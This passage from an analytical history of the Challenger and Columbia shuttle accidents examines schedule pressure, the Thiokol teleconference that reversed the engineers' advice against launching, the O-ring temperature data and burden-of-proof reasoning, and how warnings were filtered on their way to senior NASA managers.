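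Denials from people under investigation are weak evidence, and the president had appointed the commission. The flight plan is better evidence. NASA did not schedule live broadcasts by the crew within 48 hours of a launch, and the three on this flight were set for its fourth, fifth and sixth days. Launching on the 28th therefore could not have put the crew on the air that night. It would have let the president mention a teacher in orbit, but there is no evidence that anyone requested a launch for that reason. The commission concluded that NASA officials had made the decision alone.

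That conclusion is about outside pressure. The commission had no doubt that NASA had put pressure on itself, and wrote that the need to launch a certain number of flights on time "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns."

### February 19, 2004

The International Space Station's timetable affected Columbia's last flight, even though the shuttle was not going to the station. NASA planned to launch STS-120 on February 19, 2004, with Node 2, the section that would complete the station's American core. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board received several unprompted comments from NASA staff about pressure to meet a schedule, and all concerned that date.

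The board traced the date to planning in 2001, when the station was late and over budget and NASA needed to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. A task force had recommended saving money by limiting shuttle flights to the station to four a year. Planners rearranged the order of assembly to fit that limit, and the launch of Node 2 fell on February 19. Employees blamed the date on Sean O'Keefe. The White House had put him in charge of NASA to carry out a plan for the station that he had proposed while at the White House budget office. Nobody seems to have chosen the day for its own sake. At first managers thought the date was realistic and assumed they could have more time if they needed it.

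The deadline then became firmer. Every month the shuttle and station managers briefed O'Keefe, and typically more than half their slides were about the days to spare before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver with a clock counting down to February 19. Employees found it funny because they didn't believe anyone could meet the date, but they could also see from it what headquarters cared about.

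The spare days ran out during 2002. Meeting the date would have taken ten launches in less than 16 months. Four of them fell in the last five months, a workload the board compared to the one just before the Challenger accident. With Discovery in long-term maintenance, NASA decided to refit Columbia for station flights as soon as it returned from STS-107. Kennedy planned to have staff work through the winter holidays and to add a third shift in March 2003. Managers skipped or put off some tests they had called requirements. Seven flight controllers worked on Columbia's last mission without current certification. In December 2002 the managers told O'Keefe that Node 2 would most probably fly between March 19 and April 19, but they kept February 19 as the target.

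STS-112 lost a piece of foam in October 2002, while NASA was under this schedule pressure. Declaring an In-Flight Anomaly could have delayed the next flight, STS-113, which was due to bring home a station crew. A delay beyond early December would have kept that crew in orbit past its agreed limit of 180 days and made NASA miss the Node 2 date. Managers instead chose an "action", which did not risk delaying the flight.

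The board wrote in its account of the reviews that the station's needs were "surely in the back of managers' minds", but in its formal finding it said only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" them. It did not claim to have proved that the timetable caused this choice. Senior managers denied undue pressure, the workforce described a great deal of it, and the board sided with the workforce. People who volunteer complaints after a disaster are not a random sample, but the briefing slides and the screensaver from before the accident support their accounts. One worker thought the influence was probably subconscious: "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does."

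The handling of the foam strike on Columbia shows the schedule's influence more clearly. Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team during the flight and was also the launch integration manager for the next one, STS-114. The board found that most of her questions about the strike concerned what it meant for STS-114. While Columbia was in orbit, she reviewed the case for flying that managers had accepted in October and wrote to Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, that the "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She treated this weakness as a problem for the next launch.

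### Calculation, culture or power

The harshest reading of these decisions is that the managers were what sociologists call amoral calculators, who knew the danger, weighed it against the consequences of a delay and chose to risk other people's lives.

NASA did make some trades of this kind. It planned to launch two spacecraft toward Jupiter in May 1986 from the shuttle's cargo bay, using a booster called Centaur, and missing the launch period would have meant waiting a year. Centaur carried volatile liquid propellants that the shuttle would have to dump if it turned back to the launch site. In November 1985 a safety panel raised several concerns about the booster. NASA granted several safety waivers and, according to the Challenger commission, left improvements planned for a later military version off the first two boosters because of the rush to launch. After the accident it set aside more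 than $75 million to add them.

Thiokol also had a financial motive to keep the shuttle flying. Its contract offered up to 14 percent of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, and at most 1 percent for its safety record. The task force looking for a repair had five full-time engineers, out of 2,500 at the company. *The Challenger Accident* adds that Thiokol was paying for the redesign with its own money. To get more money from NASA, it would have had to request an engineering change, which meant admitting that its design had failed.

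Schedule pressure does not show that anyone knowingly risked the crew. *The Challenger Accident* argues that Marshall's managers had studied the joints, thought them safe and told their superiors so. Its use of later interviews with those managers is a reason for caution, but some of its evidence predates the accident. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on the erosion, proposed a redesign that would take 27 months and said the existing joints were safe to fly in the meantime. People hiding a gamble would probably not have told headquarters about the fault. The night before the launch, Mulloy asked Thiokol whether he was supposed to wait until next April, but he may have been impatient because he thought the warning was wrong.

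Diane Vaughan began her research suspecting misconduct and came to think that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. In her account, production pressure had become part of the culture. Engineers and managers had learned to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job, so nobody had to pressure them when a decision came up. Richard Feynman described something similar in a passage the Columbia board quotes. When engineering can't keep up with the launch schedule, he wrote, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments, the criteria are altered" so that flights can still be certified in time.

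Vaughan's explanation best fits the August 1985 briefing and the foam decision of October 2002. Under the plan presented at the briefing, the redesign was a separate project, and flights could continue while it was under way. In 2002, after years of treating foam loss as a repair issue, managers put it in a category that did not require delaying flights.

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, objected that Vaughan attributed to culture what she should have attributed to power. Some people at NASA and Thiokol could set schedules and overrule objections, and others had to accept the results. Explaining the decisions by a shared culture makes it easy to lose sight of who decided what.

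The flight rate and the Node 2 deadline support him. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at Johnson, told the Challenger commission that his staff had complained to headquarters about late changes to missions, but that the "political advantages of implementing those late changes outweighed our general objections". One shuttle worker told the Columbia board that February 19 seemed arbitrary and that it made no sense to march toward it "at all costs". The members of Thiokol's task force wrote to their managers asking for help and authority and got little of either, so they weren't under a shared illusion.

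Power explains the launch decisions less well. The officials with the most authority over Challenger's launch, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, knew the least about the joint's recent history, and nothing suggests they overruled a warning about it. Perrow's argument and Vaughan's can both be right, because senior people set the pace and the managers below them came to judge hardware by what that pace allowed. The "amoral calculator" explanation fits the decisions about Centaur and the spare parts, where the people deciding knew what they were giving up.

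### The launches NASA did delay

NASA readily postponed launches, which needs explaining if the schedule mattered so much. It delayed Challenger because of cargo, weather and a door handle. In early 1985 it canceled mission 51-E days before launch, with the shuttle already on the pad, because of a fault in a satellite. In the summer of 2002, when the Node 2 timetable already had very little slack, it grounded the entire fleet over technical problems found in Discovery during routine maintenance. Columbia was four weeks from launch. The Columbia board thought NASA had handled those problems well.

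These delays show that NASA was willing to postpone launches, though it may still have assumed that only certain problems deserved a delay. When the crosswind exceeds a set limit, the launch stops without anyone having to argue for a delay. NASA had no such limit for the temperature of an O-ring. Each delay also used up spare time, which made the next one harder to fit in. The grounding of 2002 left managers with less spare time when foam came off STS-112 that October.

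The schedule explains less about the years before these decisions. Marshall's managers turned down a redesign of the booster joint in the late 1970s, before there was a flight rate to keep up, although the program was already late and short of money. According to *The Challenger Accident*, George Hardy, who then ran the booster project, later said that cutting early tests to save money had locked NASA into one joint design. The Node 2 deadline may well have tipped the decision about STS-112, but by then NASA had been treating foam strikes as repair work for more than ten years.

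## How did engineers end up having to prove that flight was unsafe?

Schedule pressure alone can't explain Challenger's launch, because the evening before, Thiokol advised NASA in writing to wait. The company withdrew that advice before midnight, although nobody had run a new test and the forecast was no warmer. NASA's reviews normally put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to fly, so inconclusive evidence meant a delay. That evening, the burden shifted to the engineers who opposed the launch.

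### The 53-degree recommendation

NASA's Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster's motor under Mulloy at Marshall, raised the question first. At about 1 p.m. on January 27, 1986, he asked a Thiokol manager whether the forecast cold worried the company. The question reached Robert Ebeling in Utah, who called the engineers together and then telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy. McDonald testified, in hearing transcripts published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), that he asked the engineers for charts and a specific minimum launch temperature. He also told Ebeling that this should be an engineering decision and not one for program managers.

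The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked Thiokol's plant in Utah with Marshall and Kennedy. Thiokol faxed about 14 charts, several of them handwritten, and the last ones arrived after the discussion had started. Forecasters expected 26 degrees Fahrenheit at launch time, and Thiokol calculated that the O-rings would be at about 29. On mission 51-C, the coldest launch until then, the O-rings had been at 53.

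Roger Boisjoly argued that cold might make the primary O-ring move too slowly to seal in time. The ring had to cross its groove and squeeze into the gap within about the first 170 milliseconds, while the secondary ring was still a dependable backup. Cold hardens the rubber and thickens the grease around it. Boisjoly compared the effect to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

His evidence was the hardware from 51-C. In two of its joints, gas had turned the grease between the rings jet black, over nearly a quarter of the circumference in one joint and almost a third in the other. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He and Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back.

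Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53 degrees. As far as Boisjoly knew, everyone at Thiokol agreed.

NASA managers quickly objected. Stanley Reinartz said he had thought the motor was good from 40 to 90 degrees. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who signed Thiokol's readiness certificates, for his own recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. Mulloy explained why he thought the joint would seal anyway. George Hardy, by now deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he later testified that he had meant Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. He also told the group that he would not launch over the contractor's objection, so Thiokol could have kept Challenger on the ground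 by repeating its recommendation.

McDonald made one comment before the discussion broke off, and his listeners misunderstood it. He said that cold was bad for both rings but worse for the primary, because the leak check before launch pushed the primary to the wrong side of its groove and the secondary to the right side. He wanted the engineers to consider this when choosing a minimum temperature. Mulloy and Hardy took the comment as an argument for launching, because it implied that the secondary, which was the backup, was already in position. McDonald told the commission that he had never favored the launch, but he acknowledged that he hadn't stated his opposition during the call.

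### Five minutes off the line

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, but the break lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in charge of the Utah operations, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked up the table to the managers and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through.

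The managers justified launching by citing older tests in which an O-ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing. The erosion on 51-C had been only 0.038 inches. They reasoned that even if a cold ring moved slowly and lost some rubber, it had about three times the margin it needed, and the secondary ring would be in place if the first one failed. Richard Feynman asked Mason whether the joint in those tests had moved, as the real one did, and it had not.

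Mason then polled the four managers present: Kilminster, Lund, Calvin Wiggins and himself. He told the commission he had left the engineers out because he already knew the vote would not be unanimous. At this stage he asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had presented the recommendation to wait, now agreed to launch.

It is unclear how many of the engineers had come to support the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favor of launching, before or after the break, but that some had since told people they would support the decision. Mason believed that two of them had been supportive, but he admitted that neither had said they had changed their mind and that he was judging from his familiarity with them.

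At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out Thiokol's new recommendation, which was to launch. He conceded most of Boisjoly's argument, agreeing that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, and that more gas might get past the primary ring than on 51-C. But he cited the margin of three and the secondary ring, and called the temperature data inconclusive. Thiokol had argued earlier that evening that the lack of conclusive data was a reason to stay within its experience, and Kilminster was now using it to justify launching outside that experience.

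Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Several people had doubts, but each had a reason to keep quiet. Boisjoly felt he had done all he could, and he accepted that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. McDonald, at Kennedy, had not heard the discussion in Utah and supposed the engineers there might have reassessed their data. Ben Powers, a propulsion engineer at Marshall, had told his supervisor and the booster's chief engineer about his concerns, but Hardy testified that he learned of them only after the accident.

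Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed and faxed it from Utah. McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy that night. He told them he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry if anything went wrong.

For years Lund had defended Thiokol's hardware to Marshall and shown that it was ready. In testimony about his vote that night, he said that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the change until several days later. Boisjoly relayed a colleague's summary that the meeting had started from a determination to launch and left the engineers to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. McDonald recalled that in earlier reviews Marshall had made him justify very minor flaws, such as a loss of vacuum while a nozzle part was curing. He had found this unpleasant but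 thought it was how reviews should work.

All three men had an interest in blaming NASA, Lund most of all, since he had changed his vote. Mason also had reason to spread the blame, yet he said Marshall's comments had made little difference to him. But the written recommendation supports Lund's account, because it does not show that the joint would work at 29 degrees. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer."

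Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have met the demand for proof, even knowing how the flight ended. The two boosters had six field joints between them, and five held, so a prediction that cold O-rings would fail would have been wrong for five of the six joints.

### Mulloy's defense

Mulloy and Hardy rejected this account when they testified the next day (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986, hearing transcripts). Mulloy denied that he had asked anyone to prove the shuttle unsafe. He said he tested every recommendation that came to him and would have questioned Thiokol in the same way if it had advised launching without solid data.

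Mulloy had some reason to be surprised. Thiokol had judged the blow-by on 51-C acceptable even though it suspected the cold. He had then ordered several follow-up studies, including one on how low temperature affected the joint, which concluded that the O-rings would still be squeezed tightly enough. He found no sign that anyone had treated temperature as a major worry over the next year. Now, after 24 flights under the existing rules, the company was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. He gave this as the context for his remark about waiting until April. With a limit of 53 degrees, he said, NASA might not be able to launch before then. He could not remember exactly when he had made the remark, and he thought that only the people with him at Kennedy had heard it.

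Mulloy thought the 53-degree figure was arbitrary because it was only the coldest temperature at which a booster had flown. When McDonald suggested waiting until the joint reached 40 degrees, Mulloy found that illogical, because anyone who believed the data ruled out 52 degrees had no grounds for accepting 40. The commission's chairman, William Rogers, replied that 40 was more logical than 30.

On the engineering, Mulloy argued as follows:

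- Hot gas had blown past O-rings on a flight at 75 degrees, so the flight data did not tie blow-by to cold.
- Cooling the rings to 20 degrees would reduce the squeeze on them by only three thousandths of an inch, out of nearly forty.
- Rings as hard as a cold O-ring had sealed in early pressure tests of the motor cases, and in two bench tests a ring had sealed at 30 degrees.
- The leak check had already moved the secondary ring to where it needed to be, so it would catch any escaping gas before the joint opened.

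He also could not see why Thiokol would have given in to pressure, because its contract included a $10 million penalty if a booster caused a disaster, and NASA had no other supplier. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, pointed out that NASA was then looking for a second supplier. Hardy said that only a few months earlier he had refused a Thiokol proposal to fly a damaged booster segment, and that he had no responsibility for schedules. Neither man knew what had happened during the break. Mulloy said he had not heard any engineer call the flight unsafe, and that a unanimous warning from Lund, Boisjoly and Thompson would have influenced him.

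Much of this is believable. Thiokol had accepted blow-by for a year, and a project manager who accepted every recommendation without question would have been bad at his job. But when Sally Ride asked Mulloy whether he had thought he had data showing it was safe to launch at those temperatures, he answered, "No. All I did was recite the data that we had available to us." He also could not recall any other time when NASA had persuaded a contractor to reverse its advice against a launch.

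Mulloy may well have questioned recommendations to launch and to delay equally hard. But that isn't neutral if only a launch is supposed to need proof. The shuttle should stay on the ground until someone makes the case for launching, even if the case for waiting fails under questioning. Mulloy treated Thiokol's advice to delay as a claim for Thiokol to support, and when the support turned out to be weak, the launch went ahead. He could have reversed the burden of proof this way without realizing it.

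Ride also saw a problem with the argument for launching because part of it relied on the secondary ring, which NASA had not officially counted as a backup since 1982. Mulloy and Hardy replied that the 1982 ruling applied to the period after the joint had opened, and that the backup was sound at ignition. They may have been right about the mechanics, but Ride objected that engineers should not be able to reinterpret the ruling the night before a launch without going back to the people at headquarters who had approved it.

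The lack of a temperature rule for the joint also affected the next morning. An ice inspection team measured the boosters with an infrared thermometer and got about 25 degrees on the left one and about 8 degrees near the bottom of the right one, which later failed. The team did not report the readings because no launch rule covered surface temperature. Thiokol had not set a lower limit either. When Arthur Walker, a physicist on the commission, asked Mason at what temperature the company would have said no, Mason replied that they had only considered 29 degrees.

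### What the temperature data could prove

The argument about 75 degrees came from mission 61-A, in October 1985. Gas had blown past O-rings on that flight in mild weather and on 51-C in the cold, so temperature did not seem to distinguish the two. Boisjoly answered that the soot on 51-C had covered a longer arc and was much blacker. Robert Rummel, another commissioner, asked Hardy whether blow-by on a warm day shouldn't have made him more worried about a cold one. Rummel had the better argument, because a leak at 75 degrees shows only that something other than cold can make the joint leak. Cold could still make a leak worse, and Hardy himself accepted that it could prolong one.

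The comparison also left out the flights that came back undamaged, as the commission's report pointed out. The field joints had suffered erosion, blow-by or heat damage on seven flights, at O-ring temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees. Those seven flights alone show damage across most of the temperature range. The relationship between temperature and damage appears when the undamaged flights are added. These figures exclude one mission whose boosters sank.

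| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage in a field joint |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63 degrees | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81 degrees | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had no effect, the probability that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the data. The stronger leak check also complicates the comparison, because it probably damaged O-rings too, and NASA had introduced it before all four cold flights. But the pattern holds among the 15 flights from mission 41-B onward, when damage became common. All four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 90.

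These numbers show that cold made damage more likely, but not how likely a disaster was at around 30 degrees, because no shuttle had flown anywhere near that temperature. The closest tests were poor substitutes. Thiokol had fired one motor on the ground in 36-degree air without damage, but McDonald explained that the motor had sat in a building heated to about 70 degrees until about six hours before the firing. Thiokol later calculated that the motor's O-rings had been at about 47 degrees. Staff had also filled the holes in the putty by hand, which they could not do on a motor they were about to fly. The two bench tests at 30 degrees used cold gas and a gap that did not open.

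In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) estimated the risk using data from the flights before the accident. They fitted a curve relating launch temperature to the chance of damage to a primary O-ring, then estimated how often the secondary ring would fail too. They put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 percent or more at 31 degrees, and at about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60 degrees. If the six joints fail independently, 13 percent overall works out to about 2.3 percent for each joint. That agrees with Feynman's point that any particular joint would probably have held, even on a morning when it was far too dangerous to launch.

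The estimate for 31 degrees extrapolates far outside the data. The flights ranged from 53 to 81 degrees, so the estimate reaches 22 degrees below the coldest flight, when the whole range is only 28 degrees wide. The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and other curves could fit the same 23 flights about as well but give different answers at 31 degrees. Rubber might stiffen abruptly at some temperature, which would make the true risk higher, or the effect of cold might level off, which would make it lower. The later steps in the calculation rest on even less data, because only one flight had heated a secondary ring in a field joint. The three statisticians also worked after the accident, when they already knew to study temperature.

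Those are equally good reasons not to rely on the figure of 13 percent or on a figure of 0.1 percent, since anyone who claimed the joint was safe at 31 degrees was extrapolating just as far. Thiokol first recommended only that NASA stay within the temperatures at which the shuttle had flown, which required no extrapolation.

### What to do when the evidence is inconclusive

A simple calculation shows how much depends on who has to prove what. Let the cost of a delay be 1, and suppose that losing the shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad. If the chance of a loss is *p*, and waiting would remove that risk, the expected cost of launching is 1,000 × *p* and the cost of waiting is 1. Launching is justified only if

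1,000 × *p* < 1, so *p* < 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that the best anyone can honestly say is that *p* lies between 0.1 percent and 15 percent.

| Who has the burden of proof | What they have to show | Can they show it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who want to launch | The risk is below 0.1 percent | No, almost the whole range is above it | Stop |
| Those who want to wait | The risk is above 0.1 percent | No, the bottom of the range is exactly 0.1 percent | Go |

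The evidence and the stakes are the same in both rows. Two groups of honest people could agree on every number and still reach opposite decisions, because they disagree about what to do when they can't resolve a doubt.

In this example the first rule gives the better answer. If the top and bottom of the range are equally likely, the average risk is about 7.5 percent, and the expected harm from launching equals that of 75 delays. Even someone who thinks the engineers are probably wrong should wait. Suppose the flight carries no risk if they are wrong and a 15 percent risk if they are right. Launching then makes sense only if the chance that they are right is below 1 in 150, so a manager would have to be more than 99.3 percent sure that they are wrong. Mason told the commission that he had felt "a low degree of uncertainty" about whether the primary ring would seat, after conceding that Thiokol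 could not quantify the effect of the cold.

The example unrealistically assumes that waiting removes all the risk. Every shuttle launch was dangerous, and on the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, a 0.1 percent limit on total risk would have grounded the shuttle permanently. A manager should compare the harm of a delay with the risk that the delay would remove. On Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's figures, waiting for 60 degrees would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. If a loss is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, that reduction is worth about 110 delays. Waiting would have been the better choice even if a loss were only ten times as bad.

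The delay would have been short. McDonald had suggested launching that afternoon, when he expected 48 to 50 degrees, but the others told him they had already rejected the idea because of conditions at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, thought mornings would be back in the fifties by about Thursday, two days later.

Putting the burden of proof on those who want to launch has a drawback too. Somebody can nearly always think of a danger that nobody can rule out, and an organization that stopped for every such worry would never fly. But Thiokol's engineers had a physical explanation of how cold would slow the seal, and hardware from the coldest flight had the kind of damage that the explanation predicted.

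### Columbia's engineers ask for pictures

Engineers faced the same reversal while Columbia was in orbit. It was harsher in one respect, because managers turned down the evidence the engineers needed. NASA's photo analysts saw the foam strike on film on January 17, 2003, the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of where the foam had hit. Bob Page, who chaired the group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, to find out whether the Defense Department could photograph the wing.

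The Columbia board counted three requests for images, and Page's was the first. The other two came on January 21 from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers from NASA and its contractors who were analyzing the strike. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, called Lambert Austin, a manager at Johnson, on the team's behalf. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team, emailed his manager, Paul Shack, to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

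Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department. When Linda Ham of the Mission Management Team heard about this on January 22, she tried to find out who had a requirement for pictures. The managers she asked knew of none, and she had the inquiries stopped without asking the Debris Assessment Team. Shack told Rocha that the orbiter's managers were not requesting outside images, and the team concluded that it would have to demonstrate a "mandatory need" before anyone would ask again.

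To make the case for getting pictures of Columbia's wing, the engineers had to show that it might have fatal damage. That required knowing where the foam had struck, at what angle and how hard, but without pictures they could only estimate those things from blurry film. Their main tool for the heat-resistant tiles was Crater, a program its developers had calibrated on pieces hundreds of times smaller than this one. In some cases Crater predicted that the foam would dig deeper than the full thickness of the tile, but the engineers discounted those results because the program usually overestimated damage from small pieces. They had even less basis for assessing the panels along the leading edge of the wing, where the foam had in fact made its hole. The Columbia board wrote that the engineers had to prove the situation unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove it safe.

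Ham's position resembles Mulloy's. No formal request had reached her, the colleagues she consulted did not press for one, and NASA had treated foam as a repair issue for years. Hesitating over pictures would also be reasonable if they could not lead to any action, but NASA later concluded, in a study the board requested, that a rescue would have been feasible if it had discovered the hole early in the flight. It judged that hurrying the shuttle Atlantis into orbit to bring the crew home would have been very difficult but possible, and that a repair by spacewalking astronauts looked riskier.

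The threshold for taking pictures is also much lower than the threshold for delaying a launch, because pictures have a much smaller downside. If taking them is a tenth as bad as a launch delay, and a loss is still 1,000 times as bad as a delay, they are worth taking when they have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving the crew. If the chance of fatal damage was only 1 percent, and a rescue would have worked only one time in ten, the pictures had a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the crew, which is ten times the threshold.

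After he learned there would be no pictures, Rocha wrote another email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He cited the posters around NASA that told employees to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but did not send it.

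## What was lost as the evidence was summarized for senior managers?

Most of the warnings about the O-rings and the foam reached a manager, although Rocha never sent his angriest email. Each manager then told the next one less, and with more confidence. The people who could stop a launch or order pictures usually heard that somebody had looked into a problem and dealt with it. On the night before Challenger's launch, the most senior of them heard nothing about the O-rings.

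### The calls after the teleconference

Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, expected Thiokol's warning to reach the shuttle program's top managers. After a short call between Thiokol and Marshall at 5:45 p.m. on January 27, before the main teleconference, he thought the company wanted a delay. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, he recommended bringing in Marshall's director, William Lucas, and planning to take the matter to Levels II and I. At about 6:30 he telephoned his boss, Stanley Reinartz, and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the Level II program manager. Reinartz had also been on the 5:45 call but had heard only questions that needed looking into. He later confirmed to a commissioner that he was the person who had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

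The messages became shorter through the night.

| Time | From and to | What the listeners learned about the O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 8:45 p.m. | Thiokol's engineers to Marshall's managers | About 14 charts of evidence, and advice not to launch below 53 degrees |
| 11 p.m. | Joseph Kilminster of Thiokol to Marshall's managers | The cold was a concern, the data were inconclusive, and Thiokol recommended launching |
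| 11:30 p.m. | Mulloy and Reinartz to Aldrich | Nothing |
| 5 a.m. | Mulloy and Reinartz to Lucas | Some people at Thiokol had been worried, and everyone now agreed there was no problem |
| 9 a.m. | Mission Management Team meeting | Nothing; the team discussed ice on the launch pad |

Lucas also knew that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53 degrees, and he saw the fax Kilminster had signed. Kilminster had conceded that colder rings would take longer to seal, but Lucas remembered the fax as showing that the temperature would not matter. He told the commission that he would have objected if he had known how many Thiokol engineers opposed the launch.

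Reinartz had told Lucas that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous, which was true of their official positions. He and Mulloy did not know what had happened during Thiokol's private discussion. In the Marshall history *Power to Explore* (1999), Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring add that nobody at Marshall knew Thiokol's top local executives had taken part. But Reinartz and Mulloy did know that Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at Kennedy, had kept arguing for a delay, because he had been arguing with them. When Lucas described what Reinartz and Mulloy had told him, he did not mention McDonald's objections.

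Donald Kutyna, the Air Force general on the commission, told Mulloy that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy replied that he had told Reinartz and Lucas. Lucas ran Marshall but was not in the launch chain, which went from Mulloy to Reinartz to Aldrich to Jesse Moore at headquarters. Kutyna compared telling Lucas to reporting a fire to the mayor instead of the fire chief.

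Mulloy's main defense was that this was a Level III issue, which Level III had resolved. No launch rule had been broken, no waiver was needed, and the project offices settled many problems without involving Aldrich. Some filtering of this kind is unavoidable, but the call at 11:30 shows how badly it could work. Mulloy told Aldrich that the ships sent to recover the boosters were retreating from a storm, so NASA might lose some parachutes and other parts. He reported this because the launch rules included an advisory limit on weather in the recovery area. They had no limit on joint temperature, so he felt no obligation to report a danger to the crew.

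Rivalry between the centers may have contributed. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, told investigators that Marshall's managers felt some things were not Johnson's business, and that they had always reported such discussions in the past. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that Reinartz may have violated NASA's review policy by not reporting the teleconference to Moore.

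Reinartz later accepted that he should have told Level II, but doubted that this would have stopped the launch, since both organizations had agreed to go ahead. He may be right that it would have made no difference if Aldrich had received the version that Lucas got. A full account would have included the contractor's written recommendation against launching, which it had reversed within hours and without new data. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53 degrees if he had known about the recommendation. He said this after the accident, when any other answer would have been hard to defend, but he did have the authority to act on the recommendation.

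### A year of thinner and thinner reports

NASA's ordinary reviews had already been reducing the same evidence for a year. After mission 51-C, the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy sent Thiokol an urgent request for a briefing on the erosion. *Power to Explore* traces what happened to that briefing over the next two weeks:

- On February 8, Thiokol's engineers described the damage in detail to the booster project's review board and explained that cold could make erosion more likely.
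- On February 12, the presentation to the shuttle projects office barely mentioned temperature and listed the motor's problems as closed.
- On February 14, the presentation to Marshall's director covered the damage in one sentence.
- On February 21, Mulloy told the Level I review at headquarters that heat damage beyond the primary ring was an acceptable risk, partly because of "redundancy". He did not mention temperature.

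NASA had officially stopped counting on redundancy in the field joints more than two years earlier. Robert Crippen, an astronaut who attended the Level I meeting, recalled that nobody explained that the joint was a single point of failure.

A review of the entire shuttle could not repeat everything that specialists had discussed about one joint. At Level I, project managers gave details of problems they considered new or major and went through the others as a checklist. How much headquarters officials heard therefore depended on how Marshall had already classified the problem. A NASA team that investigated after the accident thought the Level I reviews had become ritualistic. They were often short, and key officials did not always attend.

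Moore got a more detailed report in July 1985, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that "he was obviously misled," though it did not think anyone had deceived him intentionally. The report covered mission 51-B, on which gas had damaged both rings of a nozzle joint. The project office told him that raising the leak-check pressure to 200 pounds per square inch would minimize or eliminate the erosion, and he left the review considering the matter closed. According to the commission, nobody told him that technicians had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints and that all four had eroded. He also wasn't told that the check could blow holes in the putty, or that the field joints, unlike the nozzle joints, had no dependable backup.

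Written records might have supplied what managers left out of their talks. After the accident, Aldrich searched the papers that the booster project had sent him. He found some figures on erosion in the 1984 review for mission 41-C. The next mention, in the review after 51-C, referred to those figures but contained no other technical data. Later papers recorded only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern.

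The program kept a separate log of flight anomalies, which each project had to submit to Level II for formal closure. Aldrich found no O-ring erosion in the log because the booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, did consider it one. *Power to Explore* quotes Mulloy's explanation that people had accepted the risk and expected erosion, so they no longer treated it as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. On December 11, 1985, Mulloy reported "No 61-B Flight Anomalies" to headquarters, although gas had eroded the primary rings of both nozzle joints on that mission, which had launched about two weeks earlier.

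Marshall's monthly list of open problems could have filled the gap, but from 1983 the rules no longer required Marshall to report problems to Level II if they concerned only its own hardware. The commission found that the lists for 1984 and 1985 went to many recipients, but the only copy for Johnson was addressed to an engineer in flight control. A safety contractor at Johnson received statistics on the problems but no descriptions. Most reports on the field joint also still carried the outdated 1R rating, which Bunn said his staff "kept sticking" on them.

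Nobody had put the damage reports together to look for a trend. Bunn said that once someone assembled the data properly, it "just jumps off the page at you." The strongest warning in Marshall's files, the formal bar to launching that Mulloy had waived six times, never reached Aldrich or Moore.

Such gaps also affected hardware that Marshall did not manage. On the mission before Challenger's, an orbiter had a serious wheel brake failure. Challenger's crew took off without knowing this, although they were due to land at Kennedy, where NASA had suspended landings the previous April after a similar failure.

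### The foam analysis

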